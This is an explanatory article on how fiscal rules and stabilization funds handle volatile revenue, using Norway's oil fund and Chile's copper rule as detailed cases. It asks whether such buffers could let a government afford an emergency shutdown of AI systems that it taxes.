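# Fiscal rules and stabilization funds for volatile revenue, and whether they could make an emergency withdrawal of AI affordable

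## How a budget can be separated from a volatile revenue

Governments use fiscal rules and stabilization funds to keep public spending steady when part of their revenue is volatile. A *fiscal rule* is a lasting numerical limit on a government's spending, deficit or debt. A *stabilization fund* is a public fund that takes in money when a volatile revenue is high and pays it out when that revenue is low. Most of the experience with both comes from exporters of oil, gas and copper, though some governments now depend in much the same way on taxes from a few technology companies. Taxes on AI may put more governments in that position, and some of them might one day have to shut down the AI systems that produce the revenue.

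### Where the swings come from

The revenues in question are mostly taxes on *rent*, meaning income above what it takes to keep an activity going, such as the profit on cheaply extracted oil. Suppose a barrel costs $20 to produce, including a normal return for investors, and sells for $80. The other $60 is rent, and a government can tax most of it without stopping production. But when the price falls, the rent falls by a larger percentage. If the price halves to $40, the rent falls by two thirds, to $20. At a price of $20, production continues but there is no rent left to tax.

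The price also moves a great deal. A new mine or oilfield takes years to open, so when demand shifts, prices change much more than output. Oil fell by around 40 per cent in 2009, to near $60 a barrel, and was back above $100 soon afterwards, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *A New Fiscal Framework for Resource-Rich Countries* (Eyraud, Gbohoui and Medas, 2023). Commodity prices as a whole dropped by about a third in the second half of 2014, then more than doubled between March 2020 and December 2022. The causes vary. In the first nine months of 2025, according to the World Bank, oversupply and weak demand, particularly in China, lowered the oil price by 14 per cent, while disruptions to copper supply helped base metal prices recover.

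Company taxes swing for a similar reason. Profit is also what remains after costs, so a modest fall in sales can wipe out much of it. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States' Tax Portfolios Drive Differences in Revenue Volatility* (2017) scores US state taxes by how far their yearly growth typically strays from its average. Total state tax revenue scored 5.0 for 1997 to 2016, meaning that collections typically grew 5 percentage points faster or slower than average. Taxes on sales and personal income scored between 2.5 and 16. Corporate income tax is much more volatile, scoring 24.5 over the fifteen years to fiscal 2024 and 39.2 over the latest five, based on the figures in Pew's *Tax Revenue Volatility*.

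Government decisions, as well as markets, can make revenue volatile. The federal tax law of late 2017 set off the largest yearly swing in state tax collections since the Great Recession, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Tax Revenue Volatility Remains High as Long-Term Trends Moderate* (2026) warns that the July 2025 law may cause new fluctuations.

### Why spending follows the revenue up but not down

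A government without a fiscal rule tends to spend what comes in. Economists call such spending *procyclical* because it rises in booms and falls in slumps, which makes both worse. The swings can be large, since commodities bring in more than 80 per cent of the budget in some countries. Eyraud and colleagues report that public spending in oil-producing countries more than doubled on average while the oil price climbed between 2001 and 2008. The gap between that spending, excluding interest payments, and non-oil revenue widened from about 15 to about 25 per cent of the non-oil economy.

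Such a gap is easy to miss in good years, because oil money fills it and the overall budget may even show a surplus. Villafuerte and López-Murphy studied 31 oil exporters and found that the long-run finances of many worsened between 2003 and 2009, while the price of oil doubled. Ossowski (2013), in *Fiscal Rules and Resource Funds in Nonrenewable Resource Exporting Countries*, calls this result surprising and attributes it mainly to the growth of these gaps and to stronger currencies.

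When the price falls, spending does not fall by the same amount. Ossowski notes that governments find it hard to shrink a programme once they have enlarged it, because a new school has teachers and pupils, and a fuel subsidy has recipients who vote. Rents add to the pressure. They seem to belong to nobody in particular, so every group can argue for a share. When cuts come, they are often abrupt, since lenders charge commodity exporters more just when they need to borrow. Governments frequently cut investment, which *How to Design a Fiscal Strategy in a Resource-Rich Country* (Basdevant, Hooley and Imamoglu, 2021) counts among the most harmful choices because the cut weakens demand immediately and leaves the project less productive.

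Another reason not to treat oil and copper revenue as ordinary income is that a country selling these resources is exchanging one asset for another. Ossowski therefore describes resource revenue as closer to financing than to revenue, and would judge a government's long-run position by its budget without that money.

### The tools

The simplest tool is a fund with a *deposit rule*, which fixes how much money goes in, and a *withdrawal rule*, which fixes how much may come out. On its own, such a fund does little to separate the budget from revenue, because the government can borrow while it saves. Ghana saved about $500 million of oil revenue in two funds between 2012 and 2014, but over the same years it borrowed roughly $7 billion on international markets, at interest rates well above what the funds earned.

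The fund needs a fiscal rule that covers the whole budget. A limit on the structural balance works better than a ceiling on the ordinary deficit, which lets a government spend more in a boom and forces it to cut spending in a slump. The *structural balance* is what the budget balance would be if the economy and commodity prices were at their estimated long-run levels. To calculate it, officials need a *reference price*, the estimated long-run commodity price that determines how much of the revenue the government may spend. Any revenue earned above the reference price goes into the fund, and the fund makes up the difference when the price falls below it. Chile manages its copper revenue on this principle.

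The rule then depends on the estimate of the long-run price. Forecasters tend to base that estimate on the current price, which undermines a rule meant to ignore it. Ossowski cites statistical work suggesting that oil has no well-defined long-term average price, so there may be no correct estimate to find. Colombia had an expert committee to help with such judgements, but its estimates treated part of the boom revenue as lasting and too much of the later shortfall as temporary, and spending stayed above what the rule was supposed to permit. The IMF adds that rules based on a smoothed price ignore the possibility that the resource will run out.

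A stricter approach, the *bird-in-hand rule*, avoids the need for a forecast by allowing spending only from the return on money already saved. It goes with a *savings fund*, a public fund for turning temporary revenue into lasting financial wealth. Norway's well-known rule for its oil money is similar. Eyraud and colleagues call bird-in-hand an extreme form of precaution, equivalent to assuming that the resource will produce no more revenue. They also point out that the rule is politically difficult, because spending stays very low while the public sees the savings grow, and a poor country may put off building schools and roads for the benefit of descendants who will probably be richer.

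Because no formula can foresee everything, many rules include an *escape clause*, which lets a government depart from the rule in defined circumstances. Mexico invoked its clause for several years in a row, and departures from the rule became almost routine. A *fiscal council*, an independent public body that checks budget forecasts and compliance with fiscal rules, can make such departures harder to hide but cannot forbid them. Of 34 resource-rich countries with a fiscal rule in 2015 and 2016, only six complied fully after the price crash, according to a Natural Resource Governance Institute count cited by the IMF (2018).

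### A worked example

An example government has ordinary revenue of 70 a year. It also receives a rent of 30 a year for three years, then 10 a year for two years, then nothing. The table shows its budget with no rule, with a reference rent of 20 (the same idea as a reference price), and with a bird-in-hand rule. For simplicity, the stabilization fund earns no interest, while the savings fund earns 3 per cent a year after inflation and the government spends exactly that return.

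| Year | Rent | Spending, no rule | Spending, reference rent of 20 | Stabilization fund at year's end | Spending, bird-in-hand | Savings fund at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 70.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70.9 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 90 | 30 | 71.8 | 90 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 20 | 72.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 73.0 | 110 |
| 6 | 0 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 73.3 | 110 |
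| 7 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 73.3 | 110 |

With no rule, spending drops from 100 to 80 to 70. With the reference rent, spending stays at 90 for five years while the actual rent falls by two thirds. Then the rent stops. The government needs 20 from the fund to keep spending at 90, but the fund has only 10, and a year later spending is down to 70. Interest at 3 per cent would have added less than 3 to the fund by then. The reference rent was not reckless, since the actual rent averaged 22 over its five years.

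Over the seven years, the government spends 600 in total, both with the reference rent and with no rule. The stabilization fund usefully moves money from good years to bad ones, but it leaves the country no richer at the end. Under bird-in-hand, the government spends only 505 and still owns 110. Its budget never gets far above 73 and is not affected when the rent ends.

### Temporary and permanent losses

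A stabilization fund with a reference price insures against a temporary fall in revenue, while a savings fund with a bird-in-hand rule insures against its permanent end. Neither is a cheap substitute for the other. Once the rent stops, the government in the example would need a fund of about 667 earning 3 per cent to keep spending at 90 permanently. That is more than twenty-two years of the rent at its peak.

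The textbook advice is therefore to hold spending steady and draw on the fund if the loss is temporary, and to cut spending to what the remaining revenue can support if it is permanent. Eyraud and colleagues add that even after a permanent loss, a sudden cut may be wasteful and socially unacceptable, so the fund can pay for a more gradual one. In the example, a fund of 40 at the end of year five would let the government lower spending by 4 a year and reach 70 in year ten. A fund of 40 is much less than 667, but still four times what the stabilization fund holds.

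A finance minister in the middle of a slump cannot tell whether the lost revenue will return. Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend assuming that some part of any large shock will last. They also recommend that governments run stress tests in advance and decide then which cuts they would make if the buffer proved too small.

The right size for a buffer depends on the shock it has to absorb. For a big oil exporter, Eyraud and colleagues arrive at savings worth about three years of oil revenue. That would cover nine out of ten simulated price paths over five years, provided the government made up half of each year's loss through spending cuts or other taxes. On the bad path they use to set the buffer, oil sells for $74 in the first year, about a seventh below the forecast of $86, and $63 in the second, about a fifth below the forecast of $80. Their estimate therefore doesn't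 cover a revenue that stops altogether.

### The question about AI

*AI-derived revenue* is public revenue from taxes on AI companies' profits, shares and staff pay, from levies on AI use, or from state-owned stakes in AI companies. An *emergency withdrawal of AI* is a rapid shutdown or suspension of AI systems already in use, which a government orders because it judges them dangerous. It may be temporary or permanent.

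Suppose that a government spends 100 a year, 30 of it from AI revenue, and that its advisers report a serious but uncertain danger in the systems that earn the money. Withdrawing them would immediately reduce revenue by up to 30 a year. Ministers may well hesitate, ask for more evidence, or settle for a partial measure. Oil exporters do not face quite this choice, because they do not decide when the price of oil falls. With AI, a buffer might matter before any money was lost, because ministers could make the right decision with less damage to the budget.

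An emergency could also come at a worse time than in the example, without two lean years before it. If the rent of 30 stopped straight after year three, the stabilization fund would hold 30, enough to keep spending at 90 for one year and 80 the next. When the order was given, perhaps nobody would know whether the systems would be back in six months or never.

The history of oil, copper and technology taxes offers some evidence on whether such a buffer could work, and three tests help in interpreting it. The first is whether the government saved money after subtracting what it borrowed over the same period. A fund with large deposits fails this test if the government took on an equal amount of debt.

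A stabilization fund helps only if its money is still there and usable when the government needs it. Politicians may have spent it already, or the fund may hold assets it cannot sell quickly. Basdevant and colleagues recommend holding cash or short-term securities, usually in foreign currency. A fund can also suffer a *correlated loss*, a fall in its assets caused by the same event that creates the need to draw on it. A fund invested heavily in AI companies' shares would very likely suffer such a loss if AI were withdrawn.

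Oil slumps reduce revenue but rarely end it, so history mostly supplies figures for estimating whether a budget could have survived a complete stop, rather than direct evidence. In the worked example, the government that spends 73 could survive a complete stop, while the one that spends 90 could not. The first government spends 17 less a year on public services for as long as the revenue lasts.

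## Norway's rule for spending oil money

Norway keeps its oil and gas revenue out of the ordinary budget. The money goes into a fund that owns shares and bonds abroad, and politicians try to spend no more each year than the return they expect the fund to earn. Norway's government is probably better placed than any other to keep running if it suddenly lost its most volatile revenue. But the fund has made Norway depend on the stock market, and the fund's managers consider a collapse in AI shares a serious threat to its value.

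### From the oilfields to the budget

The Norwegian state earns oil and gas revenue by taxing producers and by owning part of the industry, including stakes in fields and most of the oil company Equinor. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* (2025) put the taxes at 302.5 billion kroner for 2026 and other petroleum income at 254.9 billion. (A euro buys between 10 and 11 kroner.) After 36.1 billion of spending on the state's own petroleum activities, that left a net cash flow of 521.3 billion. All of it goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians usually call the oil fund.

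The rest of the budget runs a large deficit. For 2026 the government planned to spend 2,164.5 billion kroner on everything other than petroleum and collect 1,712.2 billion in taxes and other income from the rest of the economy. The gap of about 452 billion is called the *non-oil deficit*, and the Storting, Norway's parliament, votes each year to transfer enough money from the fund to cover it. With 521 billion going in and 452 billion coming out, the fund would gain 69 billion.

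This deposit rule needs no reference price, since all the money goes in whether oil sells for $40 or $140. It also makes it hard to borrow while saving, as Ghana did, because the transfer covers the whole deficit. Norway does have some government debt and expected to pay 20.7 billion in interest on it in 2026. But the ministry forecast a surplus of 539 billion for the budget and the pension fund together, so Norway was still expected to save overall.

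Despite its name, the fund does not pay pensions directly. But by the start of 2026, Norwegians had earned rights to future state pensions worth about 11,500 billion kroner, more than half of the 20,500 billion that the ministry expected the fund to hold.

### The guideline of 2001

In 2001 Jens Stoltenberg's government proposed a guideline for spending from the fund, and the Storting endorsed it. Over time, spending should match the fund's expected real return, meaning its return after inflation, which the government put at 4 per cent a year. Because the two only have to match over time, politicians can spend more in a recession if they spend less in good years.

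The guideline isn't law, and the act that governs the fund contains no percentage. The act requires the state's net petroleum income to go into the fund, and allows money out only to the state budget and only by a vote of the Storting. A majority could therefore spend 6 per cent of the fund next year by passing a budget, without amending a statute or invoking an escape clause.

The right-wing populist Progress Party opposed the guideline in 2001 and campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money, particularly on roads and tax cuts. In 2013 it entered government with the Conservatives and took over the Ministry of Finance. It kept to the guideline in office, and in 2017 its finance minister, Siv Jensen, tightened it.

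Jensen did so by lowering the expected real return from 4 to 3 per cent, starting with the 2018 budget. Interest rates had been falling for years, and the governor of the central bank had argued for 3 per cent as early as 2012. One percentage point of a 20,500 billion kroner fund is 205 billion kroner a year, over 9 per cent of what the state spends outside petroleum. The change had very little effect on the budget at the time, because the government was already spending only about 3 per cent of the fund.

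The change also shows that Norway's rule still depends on a forecast. Officials have to guess the long-run return on shares and bonds, rather than the long-run price of oil as they would under a structural balance rule. If 3 per cent turns out to be too high, spending will slowly reduce the fund even if every budget complies with the guideline.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), a white paper to the Storting, cites broad support for the fund's structure, the spending guideline and the investment strategy. The ministry is hardly neutral, but recent budget disputes mostly support its claim. In the talks over the 2026 budget, the Socialist Left Party demanded changes to what the fund may own, objecting to investments it tied to genocide and occupation. It lost, according to *Krise avverget*, a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.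 The dispute was about the fund's investments, and the percentage for the year's spending did not change.

### What counts as spending

Ministers do not apply the guideline to the sum that actually leaves the fund. They apply it to the *structural non-oil deficit*, an estimate of what the transfer would be in a normal year. It is a version of the structural balance with all petroleum income left out. The ministry starts from the actual deficit and removes whatever is unusual about the year:

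| Calculation for the 2026 budget | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Actual non-oil deficit | 452.2 |
| Interest and transfers from the central bank, deviation from trend | + 19.4 |
| Special accounting matters | + 94.2 |
| Taxes and unemployment benefits, deviation from trend | + 13.6 |
| Structural non-oil deficit | 579.4 |

Every correction for 2026 is positive, which means the state's finances looked better than they were. The largest comes mainly from a change in how the state collects income tax. The Storting abolished the special accounts for withheld tax from the start of 2026, so the state would receive the last instalment for 2025 on top of nearly all the tax for 2026. A government that treated this one-time money as normal income would have to replace it a year later.

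The corrections matter most in a recession, when tax revenue falls, more people claim unemployment benefit, and the transfer from the fund rises to fill the gap. The structural deficit stays roughly the same, so ministers can let the transfer rise without breaching the guideline.

The result is still an estimate. In October 2025 officials put that year's structural deficit at 534.2 billion kroner. By the end of the year they had lowered the figure to 525.8 billion, a revision of less than 2 per cent.

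### Why ministers aim below 3 per cent

A government that spent 3 per cent of the fund in normal years and more in bad ones would average more than 3 per cent, so the ministry wants spending in normal years to stay below that. Its earlier analyses suggest that spending 2.7 per cent in normal years will lead to a long-run average of 3 per cent. For instance, nine years at 2.7 per cent and one at 5.7 per cent average 3 per cent.

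Bad years raise the percentage of the fund that the government spends in two ways. The government may want to spend more in a recession. A collapse in share prices also shrinks the fund, so the same spending becomes a larger percentage of it. The margin has to cover both, and they may well happen together.

On a fund of 20,500 billion kroner, a margin of 0.3 percentage points is worth about 62 billion a year. The 2026 budget left only about 36 billion, because the government proposed to spend 2.8 per cent of the fund in a year when its own ministry saw no need to stimulate the economy. That rate hardly fits the recommendation in the white paper of March 2026 that withdrawals in a normal year be "well below" 3 per cent.

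### The financial crisis, the pandemic and Ukraine

The fund lost about 23 per cent on its investments in 2008, but its value in kroner still grew because new deposits and a weaker krone more than made up for the losses. Early the next year the government added a stimulus package, and planned spending went well above 4 per cent of the fund, as the guideline allows in a slump. Ministers did not need deep cuts to bring the figure back under 4 per cent by 2011, because share prices had recovered and petroleum money had kept coming in.

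Much the same happened in the pandemic. In May 2020 the government planned to spend more than 4 per cent of the fund, although the expected return was then 3 per cent. Oil prices were also low, and the state took about 300 billion kroner more out of the fund that year than it put in. Markets recovered within months, the fund ended the year larger than it began, and spending was below 3 per cent again by 2022. The fund lost about 14 per cent in 2022, but record gas revenue and another fall in the krone again offset the loss.

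In all these episodes the guideline allowed spending to rise in the crisis, as its designers intended, and the percentage of the fund being spent came down later. No Norwegian government has yet had to cut spending to match a fund that had lost a third of its value and not recovered.

Support for Ukraine was a different kind of pressure, because the need arose outside the Norwegian economy. The Storting's original 2025 budget had a structural deficit of 492.3 billion kroner. The parties then agreed to increase the support to 85 billion, and the estimated deficit rose to 542.4 billion in the first half of the year. Both deficits equalled 2.7 per cent of the fund, because the fund had turned out to be more than 1,000 billion kroner larger than the original budget assumed.

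The government kept the support at 85 billion in 2026. Without it, that year's planned spending would have been about 2.4 per cent of the fund. The governing Labour Party's *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens forslag til statsbudsjett* (2026) proposed 85 billion again for 2027, of which 50 billion would stay outside the Norwegian economy. Money spent abroad still comes out of the fund, but it puts less strain on the economy than the same sum spent at home because it does little to raise Norwegian wages and prices.

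### The budgets for 2024 to 2027

The table shows the government's figures for spending from the fund. The figures for 2024, 2025 and the first 2026 column come from the original 2026 budget proposal. Economists usually compare the spending with the *mainland economy*, the Norwegian term for the economy without oil, gas and ocean shipping.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, proposed | 2026, revised in May | 2027, proposed |
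|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural non-oil deficit, billion kroner | 410.3 | 534.2 | 579.4 | 579.0 | 608.4 |
| Per cent of the fund | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Per cent of mainland trend GDP | 10.2 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 12.6 | – |
| Per cent of budget expenditure outside petroleum | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.8 | – | – |

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026) later lowered the 2025 figure to 2.6 per cent of the fund. Part of the apparent fall from 13.1 to 12.6 per cent of mainland GDP occurred only because Statistics Norway had meanwhile raised its estimate of the size of the economy.

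A minority government wrote these budgets and had to bargain for each one. In December 2025 it needed four smaller parties to pass the 2026 budget. The adopted budget used 584.0 billion kroner of oil money, 4.6 billion more than proposed but still 2.8 per cent of the fund. The last round of bargaining, which went on until two in the morning, did not raise that amount. The Green Party won some climate measures and a commission on winding down the oil industry. Labour's parliamentary leader, Tonje Brenna, stressed afterwards that the draw on the fund was in line with the government's proposal.

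Stoltenberg, who was prime minister when the guideline began, was finance minister when the government presented its proposal for 2027. Solsvik and Wagner (2026) report in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen* that the government planned to spend 608.4 billion kroner of oil money that year, up from a new estimate of 583.4 billion for 2026. Most of the 25 billion increase makes up for higher prices and wages. In 2027 kroner the increase is 4.9 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026), and the government expected the budget neither to speed up the economy nor to slow it down. It did not propose a stimulus even though it had just cut its growth forecast for 2026 from 1.7 to 1.1 per cent.

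On 25 November 2026 Labour agreed with the Socialist Left, the Red Party and the Centre Party to raise spending from the fund by 7.4 billion kroner. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the agreed measures, which include 2 billion more for public transport, 1.9 billion for dental care, a cut in the diesel tax and extra funds for hospitals, nurseries and local councils. The parties also agreed to cut social security contributions by less than the government had planned, which brought in almost 2.5 billion.

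The agreement still lacked a majority when the finance committee sent it to the Storting on 30 November for a vote on 7 December, because the Greens refused to support it without more on climate (ABC Nyheter, *Budsjettavtalen avgitt uten flertall*, 2026). If it passed, spending would be about 616 billion kroner. The government's percentage implies a fund of around 22,500 billion, so the extra 7.4 billion is about 0.03 per cent of the fund.

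### A limit that grows with the fund

Critics object that the guideline rarely constrains spending, because the fund has grown so fast. Recent figures give them considerable support. Three per cent of the fund was 473 billion kroner at the start of 2024 and 615 billion in the budget for 2026, so the limit rose by 142 billion in two years. Every budget complied with the guideline, yet spending from the fund rose by almost the same amount, from 438 billion to 579 billion in 2026 prices, an increase of 32 per cent.

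Norway's oil fund was projected to gain over 4,700 billion kroner between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026, with about 80 per cent of the gain coming from investment returns rather than oil. The spending rule has largely separated public spending from the oil price, but it has tied spending to share prices. A long stock market boom lets the government hire more people and make more promises, much as a long oil boom does in other countries.

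In a small example from the revised budget for 2026, spending fell from 2.8 to 2.7 per cent of the fund, largely because the fund had started the year with a higher value than the original budget assumed (Norwegian Government, 2026). Planned spending fell by only 4.9 billion kroner, and it would still have rounded to 2.8 per cent of the value originally assumed.

Defenders of the guideline can reply that the fund is still there and that politicians did not spend everything the guideline allowed. Spending was 63 billion kroner below the 3 per cent line in 2024 and 58 billion below it in 2025, and the 2026 budget is 36 billion below it. A party that wants more money for dentists or buses has to argue over a few billion, against opponents who treat the percentage as settled.

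Both points seem right. The guideline has been very good at keeping the money saved but less good at keeping spending steady. The ministry nearly concedes this when it suggests studying other ways of applying the guideline, particularly when the fund's value changes a lot. A method that adjusted spending more slowly would raise it less after a stock market boom and leave less to cut after a crash.

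### If the oil money stopped

A *stop test* calculates whether a budget could have carried on if its volatile revenue had ended at once. For Norway, the obvious test compares the non-oil deficit with the interest and dividends that the fund receives. If the interest and dividends are larger, the government could cover the deficit without new oil money and without selling any shares.

| Billion kroner | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
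|---|---|---|---|
| Non-oil deficit | 331.7 | 487.6 | 452.2 |
| Fund's interest and dividends | 402.8 | 428.1 | 461.0 |
| Left over | 71.1 | −59.5 | 8.8 |

By the budget's figures, Norway passes the test for 2024 and 2026 but fails it for 2025. It passes for 2026 only because of the one-off gain from the tax change. Without the special accounting matters, the deficit would have been 546 billion kroner, 85 billion more than the fund's cash income.

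Failing this test would have done little harm, because the fund would have had to sell only 0.3 per cent of its assets to cover the 59.5 billion kroner shortfall in 2025. Shares also tend to rise in value over time, so a fund can sell a few each year without shrinking. A more useful test is whether spending stayed within the expected real return, and it did. At a real return of 3 per cent a year, a government needs a fund of about 19,300 billion kroner to spend 579 billion a year permanently, and Norway expected to have 20,500 billion.

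Most of the fund could also be sold quickly. Shares and bonds make up about 96 per cent of it, and most of them trade daily on large foreign markets. The other 4 per cent or so is in property and other real assets, which may take months to sell.

There are two reasons to be a little less confident. First, some of the taxes that Norway counts as mainland revenue come from people who work in the oil industry or supply it. If production stopped, those taxes would shrink too, and each 1 per cent lost from mainland taxes would add almost 16 billion kroner to the deficit. Second, the white paper counts it as a strength that the fund can sit out a market downturn without selling at bad prices. That would be harder without new oil money, which came to 521 billion kroner in one year.

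Even so, Norway has about as much protection against losing oil revenue as a petroleum exporter could want. If the fund held its value, Norway could lose all its direct oil revenue and still keep its public services running.

### A fall in AI shares

That condition matters more now that the fund pays for more than a quarter of the budget. Shares make up about 70 per cent of the fund by design. The share index it follows contains thousands of companies around the world, but American companies make up slightly more than half of the index. In February 2026 the ministry asked the central bank to analyse the risk that the share portfolio is too concentrated.

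Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, also tests how the portfolio would fare in a crisis. Its *Stress testing* includes a scenario called "AI correction", in which companies' heavy investment in AI fails to make the economy more productive. Investors then expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares. Losses spread from AI companies to the wider market as people feel poorer and funding becomes scarce, and central banks cut interest rates in response.

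The analysts estimate how far such a scenario would shift the main drivers of asset prices, including dividend growth, interest rates and the extra return investors demand for risk. They then calculate what each part of the portfolio would be worth. For the portfolio at the end of 2025, shares would fall by 53 per cent, real assets would fall by 16 per cent and bonds would gain 10 per cent. The whole fund would lose 35 per cent, or 7,439 billion kroner.

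That is worse than any past crisis in the same study. A repeat of the price movements of 2008 and 2009 would cost today's portfolio about 30 per cent, and a repeat of early 2020 about 13 per cent. The analysts chose their scenarios to be both severe and plausible, and they do not expect any of them in a given year. In another scenario, the world splits into rival economic blocs and the fund loses 37 per cent. The analysts note that scenarios could also combine.

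In the budget for 2026, a loss of 35 per cent would have changed the sums as follows:

| | Budget for 2026 | After a 35 per cent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fund, billion kroner | 20,500 | 13,325 |
| Planned spending of 579.4 billion, per cent of the fund | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Spending at 3 per cent of the fund, billion kroner | 615 | 400 |
| Planned spending compared with 3 per cent | 36 below | 180 above |

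To return to 3 per cent at once, the government would have to cut spending or raise taxes by a total of about 180 billion kroner. That is 8 per cent of the state's non-petroleum spending and about twice its support for Ukraine. To restore the margin as well, by going down to 2.7 per cent, the total would have to be about 220 billion.

A weaker krone might offset part of the loss. The stress test measures losses in the currencies of the fund's investments, and the krone has lost value in several past crises. If foreign currencies became 10 per cent more expensive in kroner, planned spending would be about 4.0 per cent of the fund instead of 4.3. In 2025, however, the krone grew stronger, which reduced the fund's value by 1,155 billion kroner.

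The scenario describes disappointed investors and AI systems that still work, so it does not forecast what would happen if governments ordered those systems to shut down. But it gives a rough idea of a correlated loss. In a shutdown, Norway would have one large advantage over a government that taxed AI companies and saved the money in their shares, because Norway's oil revenue would probably fall in the recession that followed but would not stop.

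### Adjusting gradually

Ministers could cut the 180 billion gradually. Under the guideline, a government should adjust over several years to any large change in the fund's value, so that the fund does not destabilise the economy. An immediate cut of 180 billion would take about 4 per cent of mainland GDP out of the budget in the middle of a financial crisis, far more than the 2.4 per cent by which the government increased its spending from the fund in 2025.

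Waiting also protects a government from reacting to losses that soon disappear. The fund fell from above 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just under 18,000 billion in April, and was rising again by the summer. Cutting spending in April to match the lower value would have needlessly removed about 60 billion kroner from the budget. The official percentage is based on the fund's value at the start of the year, so swings during the year do not affect it.

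If the 35 per cent loss were permanent, the government might leave spending unchanged in the year of the crash and then cut it by a further 36 billion kroner in each of the next five years. Each cut would be about 1.7 per cent of spending outside petroleum, which is unpleasant but manageable. If the fund earned exactly 3 per cent after inflation and received no new oil money, the government would withdraw about 540 billion kroner more over the whole period than 3 per cent a year allows. That is 4 per cent of the reduced fund, and it would permanently lower the spending the fund could support by about 16 billion a year.

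The gradual approach is cheap for Norway, mainly because the fund is so large compared with the yearly draw on it. One year of petroleum revenue at the 2026 level would almost cover the cost, as would spending 2.7 instead of 3 per cent of a fund worth 20,500 billion for about nine years. At the 2.8 per cent in the 2026 budget, saving the same amount would take fifteen years.

The guideline's weak point is that it doesn't define a large change in the fund or set the number of years for the adjustment. A government could keep spending 579 billion kroner and tell voters that the market would recover. It might be right, as its predecessors were after 2008 and 2020. If it was wrong, the reduced fund would still last about forty years at unchanged spending, assuming a real return of 3 per cent and no new deposits, so each government would have a reason to leave the cuts to the next one.

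## Chile's structural balance rule for copper revenue

Chile spends the part of its copper revenue that it expects to last and plans to save the rest, whereas Norway saves all its oil revenue and spends only the return. Chile's rule suits a country that needs schools and hospitals sooner than a fund could pay for them, and it gave Chile savings to spend during the world recession in 2009. Since then, governments have loosened their targets, missed them, and used up most of the stabilization fund. When copper reached a record price in August 2026, the budget was still in deficit.

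### How the rule works

The Chilean state owns Codelco, one of the world's largest copper producers, and taxes private mines. Copper brought in 2.1 per cent of GDP in 2025, or 9.6 per cent of central government revenue, according to *Indicador del Balance Cíclicamente Ajustado, Metodología y Resultados 2025* (2026) by Dipres, the finance ministry's budget office. Copper's share of revenue peaked at roughly a third in 2006, when the average copper price rose by 83 per cent.

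Governments have followed a structural balance rule since 2001. The formula is short:

structural balance = actual balance − cyclical adjustment

The *cyclical adjustment* is the part of the year's revenue that officials consider temporary. It is positive when copper sells above its reference price, or when the rest of the economy produces more than its trend, and the structural balance is then worse than the actual one. In bad years the adjustment is negative. The government sets a target for the structural balance, which determines how much it may spend. If lasting revenue comes to 21 per cent of GDP and the target is a deficit of 1 per cent, the government may spend 22 per cent, whatever copper earns that year.

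Ministers who want to spend have an interest in a high reference price, so the rule leaves the estimate to a panel of outside economists. In 2026 economists had until the end of June to apply. According to La Tercera's report *Presupuesto 2027*, the ministry and Dipres then chose 22 to 25 of them for each panel, and the members had to submit their figures by 24 August.

Each member of the copper panel forecasts the London price for each of the next ten years and averages the forecasts. Dipres drops the highest and lowest averages. The mean of the rest, rounded to the nearest cent, becomes the reference price for the next budget. A second panel does similar work for trend output outside mining.

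One extreme forecast therefore cannot skew the result, but the ministry still picks the members. It also publishes their reasoning without their names, so outsiders cannot tell which members have been too optimistic in the past.

### The calculation for 2025

In 2025 the central government spent 9,526 billion pesos more than it received. (A dollar bought about 950 pesos.) Dipres then subtracted the revenue it considered temporary:

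| Calculation for 2025 | Billion pesos | Per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Actual balance | −9,526 | −2.8 |
| Temporary revenue from non-mining taxes and health contributions | −563 | −0.2 |
| Temporary revenue from Codelco | −1,680 | −0.5 |
| Temporary revenue from private copper mines | −725 | −0.2 |
| Temporary revenue from lithium | 0 | 0 |
| Structural balance | −12,494 | −3.7 |

For ordinary taxes, officials compare output outside mining with its trend, then apply an *elasticity*, the percentage by which a tax rises when output rises by 1 per cent. In 2025 this output was about 0.6 per cent above trend. The elasticity is 2.39 for the monthly instalments companies pay towards their income tax, so Dipres treated about 1.5 per cent of the 13,436 billion pesos collected in instalments, or 201 billion, as temporary. For value added tax and other indirect taxes, the elasticity is only 1.04.

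Officials calculate the temporary revenue from Codelco by multiplying the copper it sold by the gap between its selling price and the reference price. In the last quarter of 2025, Codelco sold 351,000 tonnes, or 774 million pounds, at an average of US$5.45 a pound, while the reference price was US$4.09. The temporary revenue was therefore 774 million × US$1.36, or US$1.05 billion (about 985 billion pesos). Dipres gets 987 billion using unrounded prices.

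The private mines paid 5,288 billion pesos in 2025. Officials estimated that they would have paid 725 billion less at the reference price, and counted that amount as temporary.

The rule for lithium is more cautious. Officials compare lithium revenue, as a percentage of GDP, with its average over the previous five years. They treat anything above the average as temporary, but make no upward adjustment when revenue falls below it. In 2025 lithium revenue was well below the average, so they made no adjustment.

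### Three results for one year

Official documents give the structural deficit for 2025 as 3.6, 3.7 or 3.1 per cent of GDP. The 3.1 figure comes from a different method, while the other two are the provisional and final results of the same calculation. In February 2026, Dipres' *Informe de Finanzas Públicas. Cuarto Trimestre 2025* (2026) put the deficit at 3.55 per cent, which rounds to 3.6. In May Dipres raised it to 3.7. The actual deficit in pesos had not changed, but the cyclical adjustment had grown by 465 billion pesos, partly because Dipres now had Codelco's final sales figures.

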